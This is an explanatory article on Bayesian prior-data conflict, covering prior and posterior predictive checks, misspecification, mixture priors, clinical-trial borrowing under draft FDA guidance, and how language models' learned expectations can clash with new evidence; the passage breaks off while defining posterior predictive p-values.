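# Detecting when a model's built-in assumptions conflict with deployment evidence

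## What does it mean for evidence to contradict a model's built-in assumptions?

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns data into estimates or predictions. Every model also relies on built-in assumptions. The analysis of a drug trial starts with an assumption about how large drug effects usually are, and a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) starts with what its training text implied about who holds which office or what year it is. Sometimes the data contradict such an assumption, as when a user shows a chatbot a news report of an event and the chatbot replies that the event never happened.

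Bayesian statistics gives the clearest account of how evidence can contradict a model's assumptions, because it requires the analyst to state those assumptions as probabilities before looking at the data. The analyst can then define a contradiction exactly, and can show that a model may process contradictory data without making a calculation error or giving any sign of a problem.

### The basic vocabulary

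Before her first morning commute in a new town, a commuter thinks that her bus runs about five minutes late on average. She thinks the average might be three or seven minutes but is very unlikely to be fifteen. These probabilities are her **prior**, the probabilities a model assigns to the possible states of the world before it sees the data. She also assumes that delays on individual mornings typically differ from the average by about two minutes. This assumption is her **sampling model**, the assumed rule by which a given state of the world produces data.

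On the first morning the bus comes twelve minutes late. For each possible average delay, she can calculate how probable a twelve-minute delay would be, and these probabilities form the **likelihood**. If she multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the results so that they add up to one, she gets the **posterior**, her probabilities for the average delay after seeing one bus.

Two further distributions describe the delays of individual buses rather than the average delay. The **prior predictive distribution** describes the delays she should expect on the first morning, given her uncertainty about the average and the scatter around it. The **posterior predictive distribution** describes the delays she should expect next week, after learning from this week's. If θ is the state of the world and y is the data, the prior predictive distribution is p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ. The posterior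 predictive distribution has the same form, with the posterior p(θ|y) in place of the prior.

A **p-value** is the probability, under one of these distributions, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. If her assumptions imply a delay of twelve minutes or more on one morning in a thousand, a twelve-minute delay has a p-value of 0.001. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend reading p-values as degrees of surprise. −log₂ p is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. In an example from *S Values*, a documentation page for the statistics package marginaleffects, a p-value of 0.00186 comes to about nine heads. A p-value does not give the probability that the assumptions are false.

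### One observation that ought to raise an alarm

Suppose an unknown quantity θ has a normal (bell-shaped) prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The only measurement, which equals θ plus normal noise of variance 1, is 10.

With normal distributions, the update uses precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior and the measurement each have precision 1, and precisions add, so the posterior has precision 2 and variance 0.5. Its mean is the precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the measurement, (1 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 2 = 5, and a 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 6.4.

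The value 5 is an odd result because it lies five standard deviations from the centre of the prior and five noise standard deviations from the measurement, and the interval contains neither 0 nor 10. Yet the posterior is narrower than the prior, and its variance would have been 0.5 whatever the measurement was.

The surprise shows up only in the prior predictive distribution. The measurement is the sum of θ and the noise, each with variance 1, so this distribution has mean 0, variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A reading of 10 is 7.07 standard deviations from the mean. The two-sided p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², roughly the probability of a fair coin landing heads 39 times in a row.

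| Measurement | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Distance out in the prior predictive (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.07 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |

Stated uncertainty and surprise are therefore different quantities. The posterior variance measures how precisely θ is known if the assumptions hold, while the p-value is evidence about whether they hold. Updating computes only the posterior, so it does not flag a conflict by itself. Someone has to compute the p-value separately, and formal tests of a prior are largely ways of doing that properly.

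The normal distribution, whose posterior variance does not depend on the observed values at all, is one example of a wider problem. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, trace the problem to conjugate priors, the convenient priors whose posterior belongs to the same mathematical family. Learning with these priors amounts to averaging prior and data, which hides any conflict between them. Under their formulas for success rates, contradictory data can even leave the posterior slightly more certain than data that agree with the prior. For example, suppose a prior is centred on a success rate of one half and worth as much as 100 trials. After 50 successes in 100 further trials, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.035. After 100 successes in 100, which the prior made almost impossible, the standard deviation is 0.031.

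Some models do become more uncertain when the prior conflicts with the data, though not always for the right reason. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) work through a normal model in which the noise variance is also unknown. They draw 20 values from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and use a prior that puts the mean near 50. In their formulas, the squared gap between the prior mean and the sample mean increases the estimate of the noise variance. Putting the numbers into these formulas gives a posterior mean of about 2.4 for the centre and about 120 for the noise variance, although the 20 values have a variance of only 0.84. A user who saw the wide error bars would wrongly conclude that the data were noisy, when the badly misplaced prior had caused them.

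A modeller can make a model react better to conflict between prior and data by using a set of priors that differ in strength and reporting the range of posteriors. Walter and Coolen show that the width of this range includes a term proportional to the gap between prior and data, so the answer becomes vaguer as the conflict grows. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the idea to robots for this reason. Ordinary updating with a single prior does not include this behaviour, so the modeller has to design it.

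### Why more data do not always help

The reading of 10 may mean that θ is 10 and the prior was badly placed. Evans and Moshonov call this **prior-data conflict**, where the sampling model is adequate but the prior puts almost all its weight on states that the data rule out. The prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, provided it gave the true value some weight to begin with. For example, if 99 measurements average 10, the posterior mean is 9.9.

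**Misspecification** is the case in which no state of the world that the model allows could plausibly have produced the data. More data can then make an analyst practically certain of a hypothesis that the same data refute. For example, suppose an analyst allows only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 50% of the time or 60% of the time, and considers them equally likely. The coin actually lands heads 90% of the time. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the posterior odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis are about 1.4 million to one, even though 90 heads is about six standard deviations above the 60 expected under that hypothesis.

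Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the actual source of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to very large families of hypotheses and showed that the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That divergence is the average, over data from the true source, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability under the hypothesis. If d(θ) is the divergence per observation and d\* is its smallest value in the model, the posterior weight of θ after n observations behaves roughly like its prior weight times exp(−n(d(θ) − d\*)). The exponent depends only on the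 difference d(θ) − d\*, so it does not reflect the size of d\* itself, which measures how bad the best hypothesis is.

The posterior may never settle. If a coin is fair and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time, both are equally wrong, and the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and the other as the tosses continue.

Theorists of artificial agents use "realizability" or "grain of truth" for the assumption that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* lists the failure of this assumption among the basic problems for an agent that has to model a world it is part of. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning built for cases where the assumption fails.

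### May a Bayesian step outside the model?

If the posterior only ranks hypotheses against each other, evidence that all of them are bad has to come from somewhere else. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a Bayesian may look for such evidence. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) attack the view that the posterior contains everything relevant. They treat Schervish as a representative of this view, citing his 1995 textbook, which reports the position that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". The reasoning behind the position has some merit. If the hypotheses cover everything one is willing to consider, rejecting them all leaves nothing to believe. Otherwise, one should add the missing hypotheses and update as usual. On this view, a wide enough prior makes outside criticism unnecessary.

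Gelman and Shalizi argue that nobody can list every possible model. In their work in social science, they have never seen a model that came close to containing the whole truth, and however many specifications they think of, they later find others. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not solve the problem, because the analyst would have to specify how probable the data are under it, and that choice can change the posterior substantially. They treat the prior as another testable assumption and compare data simulated from the fitted model with the observed data. This comparison can discredit a model before anyone has a replacement, much as physicists around 1900 knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity.

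Their best evidence comes from Gelman's own work on the redrawing of electoral districts in American states. The usual model assumed that redistricting shifts partisan bias by a constant amount. A graph of the fitted model against the data showed that the slopes differed between states that had redistricted and states that had not. The revised model overturned the earlier conclusion by showing that the main effect of redistricting was to pull bias towards zero, whichever party it had favoured. No posterior over the original hypotheses could have led to this conclusion, because the new hypothesis was not among them.

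Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that models should be checked against data but objects to using a p-value to do it. He simulated 50 data points from a curve with occasional outliers and fitted a straight line. A plausible measure of curvature gave a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line. When he added a quadratic term, the Bayesian 95% interval for its coefficient was 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero. He concludes that a check should end in a larger model with its own posterior. The example is evidence against relying on that test statistic, or on any single one. It is weaker evidence against checking a model from outside its own assumptions, because Kruschke knew to add a quadratic term only after he saw curvature in a plot of the straight-line fit. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, keep Bayesian confirmation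 as the central method but still want the analyst to check whether the model is adequate for the inference.

A wide enough prior exists in mathematics, but no machine can run it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains why width alone is not enough. In its example, a learner has to learn a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs and starts with a uniform prior over all such functions. After seeing that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, it still gives every possible output for the input 0 a probability of 1/19. A learner with a uniform prior learns nothing about unseen cases, so a wide prior must also favour some functions over others. The paper defends Solomonoff induction, which spreads its prior over all computer programs and favours short ones. This method predicts nearly as well as any computable rival, up to a constant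 that can be large when the rival is specialised. But it is incomputable because of the halting problem, so Gelman and Shalizi seem to be right about every system that anyone can actually build.

Their position also has a gap, which they admit. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi imagine programming the whole cycle into an artificial intelligence. Inference would be no problem, and they can just about imagine automatic expansion of models, but they ask how the program would judge discrepancies between predicted and observed data without a "homunculus" inside to look at them. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had conceded something similar in 1985, when he wrote that recognising unusual phenomena and inventing new hypotheses for them "remains an art for the creative human mind" (quoted in *Why waste time philosophizing*,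 2013). A statistician practises that art by looking at a plot, but an unattended system needs a substitute, and someone has to decide in advance what kind of discrepancy it will check for.

### Three faults behind one surprising number

A tiny p-value indicates that either an assumption is wrong or a very rare event has happened. It does not show which assumption might be wrong, since three different faults could have produced the reading of 10.

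The prior may be wrong, and θ has always been 10. The sampling model may be wrong, in which case θ is 0, in line with the prior, but the instrument is far noisier than the model assumes or somebody recorded the value in the wrong unit. Or the world may have changed, and θ moved from 0 to 10 after the analyst gained the experience behind the prior. The p-value and the posterior, which has mean 5 and variance 0.5, are the same in all three cases.

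Several readings can separate these explanations, but one cannot, because in this model some value of θ always fits a single number perfectly. If the prior is wrong, new readings cluster around 10 with the expected scatter. If the instrument is noisier than assumed, they scatter widely, for example at −8, 14 and 3, and no single θ accounts for them with a noise variance of 1. A repeated recording error is harder to detect, because the readings cluster around the wrong value and only a second instrument can reveal it. If the world has changed, recent readings cluster around 10 and old ones around 0, but the analyst can see this only if the records are dated.

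The repairs also differ. More data or a better prior can fix a wrong prior, but a wrong sampling model has to be replaced. Evans and Moshonov advise checking the sampling model first, since testing the prior makes no sense while the sampling model is in doubt. They do not discuss cases where the world has changed. Formally, such a case could count as a wrong sampling model, because the assumption that θ stays constant is false, but it is worth treating separately because the repair is to discount old data that were good when they were collected. In the noisy instrument example, the prior mean was correct and moving the estimate from 0 to 5 was the mistake, so a system should not simply defer to surprising data.

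### In what sense a neural network has a prior

A Bayesian neural network has built-in assumptions in the literal sense. Its designer chooses an architecture and a probability distribution over the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains that both choices matter because, even with the same distribution over the weights, changing the function each unit applies to its input changes which overall functions are probable.

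Most networks in use have no explicitly stated prior, but they still favour some answers over others before seeing any data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the architecture as something like a prior, because simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones do. It calls the stronger claim, that training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, probably false for real networks. The starting weights also carry a bias, according to *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), in which networks of every architecture tested failed badly on tasks far from those that had shaped their starting weights. A network does not necessarily become less confident far from its training data, either. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews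 the result that networks built from piecewise-linear units continue their outermost straight piece indefinitely, and can give arbitrarily confident predictions far from any data.

After training, "prior" has another meaning, the one that matters most for language models. A **learned prior** consists of the expectations that a trained network absorbed from earlier text and applies to a new document or question. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) made the analogy with Bayesian inference precise for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On this account, the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, much as a Bayesian infers θ.

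Later tests put limits on this. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Roughly, the learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more observation, with that observation drawn from its own forecast. If it can tell which way new evidence will shift its prediction on average, it should have shifted already. The models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that newer models do better in one respect, since the stronger ones mostly state coherent probabilities within a single dialogue. Their updates were still inaccurate when they answered without reasoning first.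 Reasoning substantially improved every model on 20Q, one of the test environments.

A language model has a prior in the sense that its expectations influence its answers and compete with new evidence. The analogy is looser for the faults described in the previous section. A statistician keeps p(θ) and p(y|θ) in separate formulas and can test one while holding the other fixed. In a language model, the same weights carry both the expectations about the world and the expectations about how documents report on the world, and nobody can extract the first set to examine it alone. When a document contradicts the model, there may be no fact of the matter about whether its prior or its sampling model has failed. A check therefore has to use what can be observed from outside, chiefly the probabilities the model gives to text and the answers it produces.

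## How can a prior be tested against the data?

An analyst can test a prior by working out which data to expect under it and comparing them with the data she observes. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, made this a general procedure by comparing the complete data set with the prior predictive distribution. His p-value is the total probability of all data sets that are no more probable than the observed one. The analyst can compute it without a rival hypothesis.

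The procedure tests the prior and the sampling model together, so a small p-value does not show which is wrong. It can also give strange results, because a complete data set contains details that have nothing to do with the prior. Suppose an analyst tosses a coin 100 times and starts with a uniform prior, under which every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Every number of heads from 0 to 100 then has the same prior predictive probability, 1/101. For 50 heads, that probability is divided among about 10²⁹ possible orders, while 100 heads can occur in only one. A sequence of 100 heads therefore has a p-value of 1, while any particular sequence with 50 heads is among the least probable and has a p-value of about 0.01, which would lead the analyst to doubt the uniform prior.

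### Which part of the data matters

Evans and Moshonov avoid this result by comparing only a summary of the data with that summary's prior predictive distribution. A statistic, meaning any quantity computed from the data, is **sufficient** if, given its value, the remaining details of the data have the same distribution whatever the state of the world θ. It is **minimal sufficient** if it can also be computed from any other sufficient statistic, which makes it as compressed as possible. Examples are the number of heads for coin tosses and the average for normal measurements with known noise.

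A prior-data conflict can be viewed as a mismatch between the prior and the likelihood. The minimal sufficient statistic determines the likelihood up to a constant factor, and once this statistic is known, the prior predictive distribution of the rest of the data does not depend on the prior. For instance, given 50 heads in 100 tosses, every order is equally probable under every prior, so the order is not evidence for or against any of them.

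If t₀ is the observed value of the statistic T, and m is its prior predictive probability or density, their p-value is

p = P(m(T) ≤ m(t₀)),

where T is drawn from the prior predictive distribution. With the uniform prior on the coin, all 101 possible counts are equally probable, so the p-value is 1 for every count and the strange result disappears.

Evans and Moshonov reject the seemingly simpler test of whether the best estimate of θ lies far out in the prior, because it ignores the precision of the data. For example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument with noise variance 9 gives a reading of 3. The prior predictive variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so the reading is less than one prior predictive standard deviation from the mean and the p-value is 0.34, even though the reading is three prior standard deviations out. A reading this imprecise is compatible with many values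 of θ that are likely under the prior.

### Why the sampling model comes first

The same statistic splits the joint distribution of θ and the data into three factors:

p(θ, y) = p(y|t) × p(t) × p(θ|t).

The factor p(y|t), the distribution of the data given the statistic, depends only on the sampling model, so the analyst can use it to check that model. She uses p(t), the prior predictive distribution of the statistic, to check the prior, and draws her conclusions from the last factor, the posterior p(θ|t). Box's check uses the distribution of the complete data, p(y|t) × p(t), so it mixes faults in the sampling model with faults in the prior.

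If the 100 tosses gave 50 heads followed by 50 tails, the number of heads would be unremarkable under the uniform prior, but having only one switch between heads and tails would be strong evidence against the assumption that the tosses are independent.

Evans and Moshonov advise checking the sampling model before the prior. This order follows from the factorisation, because p(t) depends on the sampling model. If that model were wrong, a good result for the prior would not help much, since no prior can fix a model in which every value of θ fits badly.

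The factorisation also explains why the single reading of 10 in the earlier example could not separate a bad prior from a bad instrument. The minimal sufficient statistic t for one reading is the reading itself, so p(y|t) leaves nothing to test. When there are several readings, p(y|t) describes their scatter, which can be tested.

Sometimes even a minimal sufficient statistic includes something irrelevant to the prior. Suppose a laboratory chooses at random between a precise and a crude instrument and records which one it used. The record is part of the statistic because it affects the likelihood, but it is **ancillary**, meaning that its distribution does not depend on θ. Evans and Moshonov compare the reading with the prior predictive distribution for the instrument the laboratory used. If the laboratory used the crude instrument but was supposed to choose it very rarely, they treat this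 as evidence against the sampling model.

### The check on a coin and on an average

In their coin example, Evans and Moshonov use a Beta(5, 20) prior for the probability of success, with mean 0.2 and most of its weight below one half. They generate ten tosses with a true success probability of 0.9 and get nine successes. The p-value is the probability under the prior of getting nine or ten successes, since ten is the only result less probable than nine, and it equals 0.000117. The posterior is Beta(14, 21), with standard deviation 0.08 and a mean of 0.4, which is far from both the prior mean and the observed rate of 0.9.

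In another of the paper's examples, ten tosses generated with a true probability of 0.25 give one success, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.737. This is the combined probability of all the other counts. One success is the most probable count under this prior, so the paper's own formula gives a p-value of 1. Neither value indicates a conflict.

For n normal measurements with noise variance 1 and average ȳ, and a normal prior with mean θ₀ and variance σ₀², the formula becomes

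p = 2[1 − Φ(|ȳ − θ₀| / √(σ₀² + 1/n))],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With one reading of 10, this gives the 1.5 × 10⁻¹² calculated earlier. As n grows, the term 1/n disappears and ȳ approaches the true value θ\*, so the p-value approaches 2[1 − Φ(|θ\* − θ₀| / σ₀)]. This limit measures how far out in the prior the truth lies.

More data do not make every misplaced prior detectable. If the true value is one prior standard deviation from the prior's centre, the p-value approaches 0.32 as the number of measurements grows. This is reasonable, because a prior with that spread allows for errors of that size. Even with a well-calibrated prior, the true value will fall in the outer 5% in one problem out of twenty, and a threshold of 0.05 will then flag a conflict.

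When a model has several unknowns, the check can also show which part of the prior conflicts with the data. Evans and Moshonov return to the example where a prior mean near 50 inflated the estimated noise variance, and check the two parts of that prior separately. The sample variance gives a p-value of 0.478, so the prior for the noise is compatible with the data. Given that variance, the average lies about 32 units out on a scale where values beyond 2 are unusual, and the p-value is zero to seven decimal places, so the conflict is in the prior for the mean. The parts of a prior cannot always be checked separately, because this requires a statistic that depends on only one of the unknowns.

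### The answer can depend on the scale

A model has more than one minimal sufficient statistic, and the p-value can depend on which one is used. If a reading y is minimal sufficient, then so is eʸ, since each can be recovered from the other. But taking the exponential stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, which changes the probability density and therefore which outcomes count as improbable.

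Recording the data on a different scale can change the p-value greatly. In the one-observation model, a reading of y = −4 has a p-value of 0.005. If the analyst records eʸ instead of y, the same reading has a p-value of 0.50. This could happen if one chemist recorded a concentration and another recorded its logarithm.

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) remove this dependence in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* by measuring how far the data move the posterior from the prior. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the posterior average of log(posterior density / prior density). The p-value is the prior predictive probability of a divergence at least as large as the observed one. Some movement is normal, so they compare the observed movement with what the analyst should have expected under the prior.

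In the one-observation model, the divergence is 0.097 + y²/8. Its expected value before the reading is 0.35, and a reading of 10 gives a divergence of 12.6. The divergence grows as y moves away from 0, so the p-value is the same as before, 1.5 × 10⁻¹². Recording eʸ instead of y doesn't change these results, because the posterior for θ stays the same.

The two checks do not always agree, though. For 100 heads in 100 tosses under the uniform prior, the p-value of Evans and Moshonov is 1, because every count was equally probable. The divergence check gives 2/101, about 0.02, because only 0 and 100 heads move the posterior this far. Nott and colleagues show that, with large samples, their divergence p-value measures how far out in the prior the true value of θ lies when prior density is taken relative to the Jeffreys prior, a standard default that accounts for how informative the data would be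 at each value of θ. For a coin, the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. An analyst who uses either check implicitly accepts a view of which priors are neutral.

Both checks also depend on data that never occurred. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 100 tosses. If the experimenter planned 100 tosses, the p-value of Evans and Moshonov under a uniform prior is 1. If she planned to toss until the first head, and it came on the hundredth toss, the p-value is 0.01, although the posterior is the same. Evans and Moshonov defend the difference on the grounds that the second plan makes sense only if the coin can land heads, and a uniform prior puts weight arbitrarily close to the case where it never does. A Bayesian who thinks stopping rules should not affect conclusions may still see this as a reason to treat the p-value as a warning and not as part of the inference.

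### Finding out what kind of conflict it is

A single overall p-value does not tell the analyst how to change the prior. In *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) build checks for particular kinds of conflict. They place the original prior in a larger family indexed by a number γ, such as normal priors with different means or different variances. Then they calculate how quickly the probability of the observed data would rise as γ moves away from its original value:

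S(y) = d/dγ log p(y|γ), evaluated at the original γ.

A large S means that the change to the prior would make the data much less surprising. S equals the posterior average of the derivative of the log prior with respect to γ, so the analyst can compute it from the posterior. She then compares it with the values that the original prior predicts.

Checking a prior against different families of priors can distinguish between kinds of conflict. Suppose 20 unknown quantities each have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an analyst measures each once with noise variance 1. If all 20 readings are 0.8, a check using a family of priors with varying means gives a p-value of 0.006, while one using a family with larger variances gives more than 0.99. This indicates that the prior is centered in the wrong place but is not too narrow. If ten readings are 3 and ten are −3, the check on the mean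 gives 0.5 and the check on the variance gives about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, which indicates that the prior is too narrow.

Like any targeted test, this method is limited because the analyst has to think of the relevant family. Nott and colleagues use one family to check the prior implied by the LASSO, a regression method that shrinks coefficients towards zero, and several other families for a problem in quantum physics. They do not propose picking the best-fitting γ as the new prior. A replacement would need its own justification and check.

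*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) extends these checks to models that combine several data sources, including a model of influenza severity. It builds on node-splitting, which estimates the same hidden quantity once from one source and once from all the others, then compares the estimates. In these multi-source models, the "prior" for one source is largely a summary of the other sources, so a conflict may mean that two data sets are inconsistent with each other.

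### When no conflict appears, and when conflict does no harm

A p-value near 1 does not mean that a prior is good. If the prior variance in the one-observation example were 10,000 instead of 1, a reading of 10 would have a p-value of 0.92, and as the variance grows, the p-value approaches 1 for any reading. Evans and Moshonov consider this correct, because data cannot contradict a prior that favours no particular values. They suggest that a prior should count as noninformative only if no data could conflict with it. However, this also means that an analyst can always pass the check by using a prior vague enough to discard what she knew.

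The p-value can also be very small when the prior does almost no harm. With the 99 readings averaging 10 from the earlier example, it falls to about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, which is stronger evidence of a conflict, even though the prior by then has almost no effect on the estimate. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the p-value whether she needs to act.

Evans and Moshonov propose a separate test of whether a conflict does harm, which is to repeat the analysis with a noninformative prior and see whether the answer changes by an amount that matters in practice. In the coin example with nine successes, the most probable value of θ is 0.39 under the Beta(5, 20) prior and 0.90 under a uniform prior, so the conflict matters. More data would make it unimportant. By their formula, the two values would differ by less than 0.05 after about 440 tosses, whatever the results.

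Some Bayesians object to testing priors on the grounds that if a prior sincerely expresses someone's beliefs, surprising data are a reason to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule, not to declare them defective. Evans and Moshonov accept that a conflict need not lead anyone to abandon a prior, but they think people who rely on the analysis should know about it. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, add that the analyst chooses the prior just as she usually chooses the sampling model, and that a defective prior is much easier to replace than a defective sampling model.

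The objection is strongest for one person reasoning alone with beliefs she has fully thought through. It is weaker for most priors in use, which come from old data, expert interviews or convenience. Testing a prior can also be useful when the belief behind it is sincere. In an example from Nott and colleagues, analysts base a prior on an earlier experiment. After finding a conflict, they investigate, learn that someone misreported the earlier data, and correct the prior.

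### What to do about a conflict

If the sampling model is sound, collecting more data is the most defensible response to a conflict, but it may be too expensive or too slow. The analyst can also switch to a more weakly informative prior. Evans and Moshonov warn that adjusting a prior simply to remove a conflict is hard to justify scientifically, because the data then influence the result through both the choice of prior and the update. Nott and colleagues are more permissive. They think whether the adjustment is justified depends on why the conflict arose, and they point out that analysts routinely revise sampling models after looking at data.

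An analyst can avoid this problem by including her doubts in the prior beforehand. A **mixture prior** combines an informative component and a vague one with fixed weights. In the one-observation example, suppose she gives 90% weight to the original prior, which has variance 1, and 10% to a prior with the same mean and variance 100.

When the reading is 10, its prior predictive density is 3.9 × 10⁻¹² under the narrow component and 0.024 under the wide one. Multiplying these densities by the prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and normalizing gives the narrow component a posterior weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Almost all the weight is then on the wide component, whose posterior mean is 10 × 100/101, so the estimate moves from 5 to about 9.9.

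| Measurement | Posterior mean, original prior | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior variance, mixture | Posterior weight of narrow component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.86 | 1.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.90 | 0.99 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The mixture hardly changes the answer when the data agree with the prior. The posterior variance now depends on the reading, rising to 1.66 at a reading of 4, where it is unclear which component applies. It falls again at a reading of 10, where the ambiguity is gone. The weight of the narrow component also gives a running measure of how strongly the data count against the original prior.

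This protection depends on the sampling model being right. If θ is 0 and the instrument is faulty, the mixture moves the estimate from 5 to 9.9, further from the truth. The mixture also makes the conflict harder to detect with a prior predictive check, because the p-value for a reading of 10 is about 0.03, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻¹² under the original prior. An analyst who wants to detect conflict as well as get a robust estimate should therefore test the informative component separately.

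### Borrowed data in clinical trials

These methods matter in practice for drug trials, where patients are scarce and earlier results are often available. A trial in children may use a prior based on results in adults, or a new trial may reuse placebo data from an old one so that fewer new patients receive a placebo. If children respond differently from adults, or if standard care has improved since the old trial, the borrowed data can distort the estimated effect of the drug.

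In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which was still a draft in October. It quotes Evans and Moshonov's definition of prior-data conflict and recommends that companies simulate a trial before running it, under a wide range of true drug effects including none, to see how a conflict would affect the conclusions. It also recommends that the final report assess whether a conflict occurred and show the results under priors that borrow more or less information.

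The FDA distinguishes static from dynamic discounting of earlier data. A static method reduces the influence of those data by a fixed amount, for example by raising the prior to a power below one. In the one-observation example, a power of one half doubles the prior variance, giving estimates of 6.7 for a reading of 10 and 1.3 for a reading of 2. This fixed discount weakens the prior even when the data agree with it, and still leaves a large error when they do not. Dynamic methods, such as the mixture prior, borrow less from the earlier data as the disagreement grows. The agency notes that they often perform better but require more choices, including how fast the borrowing should decline. When a paediatric trial uses adult data, the agency considers some discounting necessary in many cases, because the adult results alone might otherwise meet the criteria for success regardless of the children's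 results.

Even with dynamic borrowing, using more prior information raises the maximum probability of approving an ineffective drug, according to a poster by EFSPI (2025), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians. If regulators hold this maximum to its usual limit, borrowing cannot increase the chance of detecting an effective drug. Borrowing therefore helps only if one accepts a higher risk when the prior conflicts with the trial data, because one considers such conflict unlikely. The FDA argues that this error rate is a poor measure of how much a trial borrows, since it is calculated by assuming that the drug has no effect, while the prior rests on evidence that it has one. This is a reasonable point about measurement, but the earlier evidence may still be irrelevant to the trial.

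Software now automates much of the checking. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes an R package that builds priors from expert opinion or old trials, tests them for conflict with the data and writes a report for regulators. In a demonstration on a made-up cancer trial, the package combines two experts' opinions into a prior with a mean response rate of 36% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. At the interim analysis, 18 of 40 patients (45%) have responded. The Box p-value is 0.50, and the package reports no conflict.

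That result gives the prior only limited support. By Penn's formulas, any number of responses from 5 to 24 out of 40 (12.5% to 60%) would have passed at the 0.05 threshold, but the trial is meant to distinguish a response rate of 30% from one of 40%. Penn acknowledges that such checks usually lack the statistical power for a yes-or-no decision.

The package prints five measures of conflict, but Penn cautions that they are not independent evidence, since they all depend on the distance between prior and data relative to their spreads. The measures also use a normal approximation, which can be poor in small samples. In the coin example with nine successes in ten, the approximation gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, while the exact value is about 10⁻⁴. Both indicate a conflict, but the approximation greatly exaggerates how surprising the data are.

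European regulators have not yet decided what they will require. Slides from a European Medicines Agency workshop (EMA, 2025) list as open questions how much difference between old and new control patients is acceptable and how a conflict should affect the final decision. EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) includes prior-data conflict and robust priors among the topics for future guidance, with a draft planned for September 2027 and a final version for June 2028.

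## What do posterior predictive checks catch, and what do they miss?

A prior predictive check measures how surprising the data are under the model before fitting. A **posterior predictive check** measures how surprising the same data are after fitting, by comparing them with data simulated from the fitted model. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, describe it as probably the most widely used check of its kind, because it needs little beyond the simulations that a Bayesian analysis already produces. It is good at finding some faults in a sampling model, but it can pass a model whose prior strongly conflicts with the data.

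### Comparing the data with replicas

Donald Rubin gave the method its formal Bayesian definition in 1984, and Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, developed it into the form that most analysts now use:

1. Fit the model and draw a value of θ from the posterior.
2. Use the sampling model to simulate a **replica**, a data set of the same size that this θ could have produced.
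3. Choose a **discrepancy**, a number that measures one way in which data can depart from the model, and calculate it for the real data and for the replica.
4. Repeat this for many draws of θ, and count how often the replica's discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

The resulting proportion estimates the posterior predictive p-value,

p = P(D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y),

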